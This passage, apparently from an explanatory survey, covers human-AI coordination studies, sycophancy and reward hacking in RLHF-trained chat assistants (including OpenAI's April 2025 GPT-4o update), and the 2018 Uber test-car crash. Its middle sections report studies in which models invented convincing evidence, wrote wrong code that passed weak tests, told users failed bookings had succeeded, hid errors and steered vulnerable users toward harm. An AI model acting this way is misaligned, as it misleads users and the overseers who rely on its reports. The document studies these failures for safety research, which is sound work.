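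Jha and colleagues returned to self-play but kept changing the kitchen, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), maximises the average of S(π, π; m) over kitchens m. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this experiment in 2019, reasoning that an agent might need more general habits to cope with many kitchens. For example, a rule such as "always walk clockwise" is little use in a kitchen with no ring to walk around, but getting out of the other cook's way helps almost everywhere.

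Eighty people played with the agents, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. CEC had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher than FCP, which had. It scored lower than E3T, another specialist, which adds randomness to its training partner's moves and learns to predict them. But people rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person can lower the score when the person's plan is poor.

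CEC does not remove conventions entirely. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues (not the same Zhang as in *FAITH*) tested it on a task much like the left-or-right game, where two agents must go to the same one of two places to earn a reward. With a new partner and new locations, CEC scored about half as much as their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP).

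CECP trains several partners by self-play across many kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then practises with six of these partners and their earlier versions, again across many kitchens, to maximise the average of S(π, πᵢ; m). It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step:

J = (average score) − λ × (prediction error)

The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network can predict it well only by learning to anticipate the partner. Without this prediction task, the agents did clearly worse when paired with one another.

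In the human study, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents in random order. Teams with CECP had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents. The six did not include E3T, the specialist that had outscored CEC, so whether CECP would also beat E3T is still unknown.

The agent seems to estimate its partner's ability. In one situation, it drops its onion in the nearest pot if its partner is a fully trained agent, but takes it to another pot if the partner is a beginner, so that they complete at least one soup. With human partners, its estimates only loosely matched the experience the partners reported.

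CECP did better with people than FCP and CoMeDi, even though its training partners were no more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently each method's partners acted in the same situation, and CECP's scored 0.30, FCP's 0.31 and CoMeDi's 0.43. Partner variety therefore cannot fully explain CECP's results. The changing kitchens and the prediction task probably account for much of its lead.

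### People adapt too

A team can get a decent score even when the person does all the adapting, because the score includes whatever the person does to make up for the agent's faults. In Carroll's Cramped Room, the self-play agents stuck to one route for delivering soup even when somebody was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed pairs over several games. Human pairs improved as they worked out a shared strategy, while the scores of human-AI pairs stayed level. People paired with an AI still changed how they played, tending to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, but the score alone would not have shown this because it made no difference to the team's performance.

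Most of these studies use very short games, which leave little time for either side to adapt. Strouse's games lasted a minute, and both Jha's and Zhang's lasted 200 time steps. Some studies give people longer with each partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses four-minute games to observe adaptation within a game, and in *CooT* (2025) 36 people each played eight games with every agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also includes teams of two people and one AI, in which the agent has to coordinate with two people who are also adapting to each other.

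Tests with artificial partners can't replace tests with people. In a study with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and attributed this to differences in how well people knew the game. The game may also be too easy a test, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen and neither has to work out what the other knows. *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls the original inadequate for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners, and adds kitchens where the recipe changes and an agent can see only the squares next to it.

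### Points and preferences

CEC's better ratings despite its lower score fit a wider pattern in which people's preferences do not always follow scores. In Strouse's study, people clearly preferred the agent trained on a human model to the one from the group that had trained together (p = 0.003), although they delivered about as many soups with each.

The largest study of this question used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and may give each other only a few hints. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents and rate them as teammates. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between team score and rating was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Two agents that were especially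 good at playing with unfamiliar AI partners got some of the lowest ratings.

People reacted strongly to moves that looked senseless. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the card plays they flagged, 43 per cent involved a card the agent should have known it could not play. Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding a useful card in one more move out of a hundred goes with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random player, the agents differed by only half a percentage point in how often they did this, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

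Fairness may matter as well. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of a target-collecting game, neither the person's score nor the agent's had a notable effect on which agents people preferred. People liked agents that kept the two scores close, and they minded being outscored by the agent more than outscoring it.

*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) argues that researchers should judge human-AI teams on people's preferences as well as on performance, particularly when little is at stake. This seems right for a game like Overcooked, where a collision wastes a move or two. In work where errors cause injuries, a high rating would not make up for worse performance, and none of these studies tested such work.

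### Helping without knowing the goal

Both cooks in Overcooked normally know what they are trying to make. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does while also helping.

Suppose the assistant is helping to build a house and thinks it equally likely that the next wall should be glass or brick. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Then the person places a glass block. If people do this 90 per cent of the time when they want a glass wall and 30 per cent of the time when they want a brick one (for a window, say), the probability that this person wants glass becomes

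0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Placing another glass block now has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so helping is worthwhile. The calculation depends on the 90 and 30 per cent figures, so the assistant needs a good model of how people act.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to building houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. The houses measure at most 9 by 8 by 8 blocks, and the researchers estimate there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

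An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm uses one network to predict which block the person wants at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, then tries out sequences of moves for both players and picks the assistant's most promising action. The assistant trained with a simulated person based on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. A model that only imitated these people was too slow, finishing 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared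 with 80 per cent for real people. Combining imitation with search raised the model's figure to 75 per cent.

The researchers compared the result with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what a person building alone would do next, much as coding assistants complete a programmer's code. The other also learned to copy an expert human assistant. The table shows average results with the simulated person.

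| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the better imitator, with the new assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant removed the others of the same kind.

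As in Overcooked, copying a person did not produce a good partner, even when that person was an expert assistant. But the imitator learned from only nine sessions of expert help and might have improved with more.

The study did not include an assistant trained on human comparisons of its behaviour, the method used for the backflip. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people would have had to judge single actions, more than half of which are movements, and that it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. Their experiments therefore show that the assistance game beat imitation, but they don't show whether it beats training on human feedback.

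They argue that it should, because an assistant trained on people's ratings can gain by fooling them, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on whether the house is right, whatever the person believes. The game also gives the assistant a reason to find out what the person wants before acting. This works in Minecraft because the training program has the blueprint and can count the correct blocks. The participants also had an exact, unchanging goal, which people asking for help often lack.

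Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a setup for chat assistants in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant could no longer gain by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge.

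## Chat assistants trained on people's approval

A chat assistant can earn reward because people like its reply, whereas agents in Overcooked score only when the team delivers a soup. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a training reward based on users' ratings. The update did well in tests and trial users liked it, so OpenAI discovered the problem only after the full release.

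This fault is called sycophancy, which means supporting a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. In experiments, training on approval also made wrong answers more convincing and led models to conceal failed work. Researchers have tried several remedies, but each has worked only partly.

### From approval to behaviour

A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece in a huge collection of text, then to imitate good replies. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and the reward usually applies to the whole reply. The reward often comes from a reward model, which developers fit to people's comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the backflip example.

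Unlike the backflipping robot, a language model is already useful when this training starts, so developers limit how far the training can change it. They measure the change by the KL divergence:

KL = average of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability of reply y under the starting model, π(y) is its probability under the trained model, and the average is over the trained model's replies. Training maximises the average reward minus KL/β, so a larger β allows more change from the starting model. The best policy under this rule multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

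Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain how a slight bias grows. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user 70 per cent of the time. The reward model gives agreement 1 point and correction 0. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 54 per cent of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.12. With β = 3, it agrees 90 per cent of the time, with a divergence of 0.78. If the starting model had almost never agreed, the same reward would have changed little, because this kind of training can only multiply the probability the starting model already gives each response.

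### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as another signal. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

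Giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering one 0, while users' ratings give the flattering reply 2 points and the honest one 0. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.4. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6, although neither signal has changed.

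OpenAI published neither the real weights nor a test that removed one change at a time, so user ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the model had generally done well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But this test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to the training, so it was poorly suited to showing that the ratings were misleading.

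Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

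Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the figures looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, offer some versions to volunteers first, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It planned to count long-term satisfaction more heavily in training. Neither account includes results showing whether these changes worked.

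### When a higher score means a worse reply

Users' ratings were a poor measure of quality in this case, but even a fairly good measure can become unreliable if a model is trained too hard to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge replies at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's replies against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

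In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and a program picks the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The true score, meaning the one from the large reward model, followed the curve

R = d (a − b d), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constants a and b depend on the small reward model. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. Picking the best of 10 replies then gives a true score of 0.90, and picking the best of 1,400 gives 1.25. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the true score to 1.16, although the small reward model rates the chosen reply higher than in the other two cases. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d in place of the second d.

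Part of the explanation is that the highest-scoring reply is often one that the reward model happens to overrate. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, such random errors would slow the improvement but not reverse it. They suspect that the decline comes mainly from replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer more useful. The endless rallies in Pong had a similar cause.

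Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. These experiments leave out errors by human judges, such as the false grasp, because the large reward model was correct by definition.

Developers can also train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem, and that much the same formula describes it.

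Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of human data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. Leaving out a factor for how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt, the improvement over the starting model is at most roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, ln M})

where σ is how much the replies vary in true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. If K is large enough not to matter, 3,000 comparisons allow an improvement of about 4.0σ and 300,000 allow about 5.0σ. A hundred times as much human work therefore raises the limit by only a quarter. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7, and going further risks the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

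The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Here too, a large reward model took the place of people.

### Judges who accept wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, with real people as the judges. The study used two fairly small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs. The first model had to choose between two possible answers to each question and argue for its choice.

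Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after the training. For the answers, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models. For the programs, the model received a reward if its code passed two easy tests, which imitated the students' checks.

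| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after training, but the share of correct ones barely rose. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

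These were errors of judgment rather than carelessness, so they are a different problem from the lapses of attention that a test driver may have. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even where they passed fewer of the benchmark's own tests than before.

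Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly recognised faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to produce it.

The study covered only two tasks, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. But many developers collect ratings from people who spend even less time on each reply. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of replies got the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language became more common. In a test on political topics, for instance, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8 per cent.

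### Users who are easier to please

A model usually has little information about the paid evaluators who rate its answers, but a user's own messages can show what that person wants to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update. They used other language models to simulate users who asked for personal advice, discussed politics or tried to book tickets.

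The models had already been trained for safety, but they began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, they encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking failed, the models told users that the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and gave better ratings for good news.

The researchers then made only some of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If the model did this in 90 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users, 1.8 per cent of all conversations would contain a harmful reply, and an inspector who read 50 at random would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic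 language found no difference between the original model and one trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users.

No real people took part, so the study can't show how many users would reward such replies. It does show that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. The A/B test of GPT-4o also relied on averages, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users.

### How biased and uncertain the ratings are

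Two studies from 2026 help explain where the errors come from. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

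They then used best-of-n sampling to test the effect of this bias. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and rarer on the others. Whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on what the reward model learned from people.

Human preferences may also be less firm than the method assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026; not the Wu of the driving study) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One person praised the swapped reply as specific and accurate although it contained factual errors.

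This suggests that many choices reflect weak preferences, which another person, or the same person on another day, might reverse. It does not mean that 91 per cent of human ratings are wrong, because a normal rating system would have stored the original choice, and some people may have noticed the swap without saying so.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the preferences reversed. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the problem. Errors in close comparisons, where people are least sure, did much more damage than errors in clear ones. With half of all preferences reversed, the labels contained no information, and best-of-n sampling did no better than picking a reply at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen replies still rose as the number of replies increased.

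### Judges who see only part of the work

Even a careful judge with firm preferences can be wrong when they can't see part of the work. This matters more as assistants search the web, run programs and make bookings in the background.

Suppose one assistant fails at 30 per cent of its tasks and hides four out of five failures, while another fails at 20 per cent and reports them all. A judge who checks 100 tasks from each sees 6 failures from the first and 20 from the second. If the judge counts every task without an error message as a success, the first assistant appears to succeed 94 times and the second 80. They actually succeed 70 and 80 times, so training on these judgments would favour the worse assistant.

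Doubting both assistants equally does not change their ranking. If the judge assumes that only three quarters of each assistant's apparent successes are real, the estimates fall to 70.5 and 60, and the first assistant still scores higher. The judge would have to know which assistant hides its failures.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. They assume that the judge sees observations o, forms beliefs about what really happened, and rates the work by its expected value under those beliefs:

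G_obs = average of G(s), weighted by the judge's belief in s given o

Here, s is a possible course of events and G(s) is its true value. Training then maximises G_obs instead of G. In the example, a hidden failure has a true value of 0, but the trusting judge gives it 1. The first assistant hides failures in 24 per cent of its tasks, so the judge overrates it by 0.24 per task on average.

Lang and colleagues proved that if training on such judgments produces a policy that is not truly the best, it has at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. It may make its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may give up real value to make good work more visible, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that the judge is otherwise consistent and that the same events always produce the same observations.

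In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user will not see them. If the user is not suspicious enough of a missing message, the assistant learns to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a user who is too suspicious of silence teaches the assistant to produce long, unwanted reports.

The researchers also tried including the judge's beliefs in the training calculation. This produced the best policy in three of four small test cases, one of them by luck, whereas standard RLHF failed in all four. But a developer would have to know what each judge believes. Even then, different goals can sometimes explain the same judgments equally well, and the developer cannot find out which is right by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

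### Waiting for the outcome

If people misjudge a reply because they cannot yet see its consequences, a developer can ask them to rate it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants this way. Instead of waiting for real purchases, they used a language model to simulate what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet the customer's needs. A judge then used this information to rate the assistant. The simulation can contain errors, but training does not reward a falsely optimistic reply as long as the reply cannot influence the simulated outcome.

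A language model also acted as the judge during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. They had to find a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could get the details only from the assistant. Later they learned whether their purchase had the feature.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
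| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, so an immediate survey would not have shown the difference. This is strong evidence for the method in a simple shop, where a product either has a feature or doesn't. It may take years to learn whether advice about a career or an illness was right, and a simulation of the result would be much less certain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need more elaborate simulations.

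### Help from other AI systems

Another language model can help people judge the first model's work by criticising a reply, writing tests for a program, or arguing against the first model in a debate that a person judges. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had tried all of these methods but had rarely tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones people need the most help with.

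Developers can also leave some decisions to an AI judge. Williams and colleagues used one to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This behaviour was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

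AI judges can also be too agreeable. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between two replies, then pressed them to change their choice. Among the thirteen with usable results, the median model switched 91.4 per cent of the time. A second AI opinion may therefore not be independent, especially if the judge can see which answer the user or the first model favours.

### Checks and written rules

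When software can check the answer, the reward does not have to depend on anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues repeated their training, this time rewarding correct answers and programs. The model was correct more often, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often than after training on approval.

However, a check catches only the errors it tests for. The two easy tests in the main programming experiment were also automatic, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed them. It is much harder for a wrong program to pass the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. No such tests exist for most advice, including the personal advice that many people now seek from ChatGPT.

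Written principles can cover these cases by telling a judge to value honesty above agreement. One of the filters in the study by Williams and colleagues used a list of principles, but it did not clearly work better than the simpler instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the rule had little effect because the release process did not test for sycophancy and other rewards encouraged it.

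Shapira and colleagues propose turning such a rule into a penalty. The program would subtract points whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, using the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In the example with β = 1, that penalty is 1 point, exactly the amount by which the reward model favours agreement. They proved that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while achieving that goal, but did not test it in training. The method also requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and a model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

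### How much still depends on human judgment

It is hard to say how much the training of the most advanced models in 2026 still depends on human judgments. In 2025, OpenAI described a mixture of rewards for correctness, safety, helpfulness and users' approval, but did not say how much each counted. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still described learning from user preferences as a typical part of training.

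Counting human ratings would understate people's influence, because a reward model trained on past ratings goes on to score millions of new replies. People also write the principles, choose the tests and decide when a model is ready for release. OpenAI relied on approval a second time when making that release decision. It later wrote that users' feedback is critical to such decisions, but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly.

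## A test driver as the last safeguard

The people who judged chat assistants made mistakes while paying attention, but a supervisor can also fail by not watching. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Many human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning systems assume that a person who is supposed to be watching will step in when necessary. Uber had not trained the car this way, but the collision is a well-documented test of that assumption.

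The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had the car's sensor data and a video of the operator. It concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had made operators more likely to be inattentive and their inattention more dangerous.

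### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a fixed test route at night. The road was lit, and the car was traveling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). It used radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
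|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classed her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
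| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, predicted a collision and held back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off as the operator took over | Turned the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path. A program needs at least two positions to tell which way something is moving, and Uber's program discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, leaving it with only one. When it briefly kept classifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed that she would follow the lane. It also had no rule for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers met them regularly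 and had practised for them.

Uber had restricted emergency braking because it feared false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the program waited for one second. During that second, the program could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but the program did not alert the operator that the wait had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the wait, the program sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

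The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the collision later happened. At 45 mph, a car covers about 530 metres in that time. The operator told investigators that the car's own tablet had required attention just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

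The investigators calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. When the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was about 74 metres ahead and would have been within a driver's normal field of view. The car needed about two seconds to stop, so the driver would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking. A driver who noticed the pedestrian as soon as the radar detected them would have had 3.5 seconds. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

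### How Uber came to rely on one person

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording simpler, gave both jobs to the driver and used the freed staff to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and there was no second person to spot hazards or object if the driver used a phone.

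A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so this number is a poor measure of how common phone use was. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The operator had a clean disciplinary record and had received a reward for good performance.

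Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in physical tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and ran both systems together.

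The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly influenced by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of such tests.

### Rare failures and falling attention

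Research on automation complacency long predates driverless cars. The NTSB cites evidence from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less reliably when a system rarely fails. Hours of checking turn up nothing, so their attention drifts. When the system does fail, they have to look up, understand the situation and choose a response before they can act.

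About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system announced that it was about to switch itself off, and the operator took control three seconds later. The alert before the collision came 0.2 seconds before impact, so even a response ten times as fast would have been too late. The earlier handover was also easier, since no hazard required a decision.

The investigators call the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible because the operator had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode. But the show began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator's attention did not simply fade during the drive. We can't tell from one trip how much of the behaviour came from trust in the car and how much from boredom or habit.

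Falling attention can cancel out the benefit of a better machine. The accident rate of a supervised system is roughly

accidents per hour = hazards per hour × share of hazards the supervisor misses

Here, a hazard is a situation that will end in an accident unless the supervisor acts. Suppose a car meets a hazard every 10 hours and its supervisor misses 5 per cent of them. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per hour, or one every 200 hours. Engineers then improve the car so that it meets a hazard only every 100 hours, but the supervisor relaxes and misses half of them. The accident rate is still 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per hour.

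| One hazard every | Share missed | Successful takeovers per 100 hours | One accident every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5% | 9.5 | 200 hours |
| 100 hours | 50% | 0.5 | 200 hours |
| 100 hours | 80% | 0.2 | 125 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 100% | 0 | 1,000 hours |

These numbers are invented, because nobody measured what share of hazards Uber's operators missed. From the first row to the second, takeovers become 19 times rarer while the accident rate stays the same. As with the driving agents, a falling takeover rate alone does not show that the car has become safer.

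In the last row, the car is safer with nobody paying attention than it was at the start with a careful supervisor. Complacency is therefore most dangerous between those two stages, when the system is good enough to seem reliable but still needs help.

A second supervisor could reduce the number of missed hazards. If two people each missed half of the hazards independently, only a quarter would get past both. But people in the same car are not independent. Each could relax because the other is watching, or they could distract each other, so the benefit could be smaller.

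### Helpers at a distance

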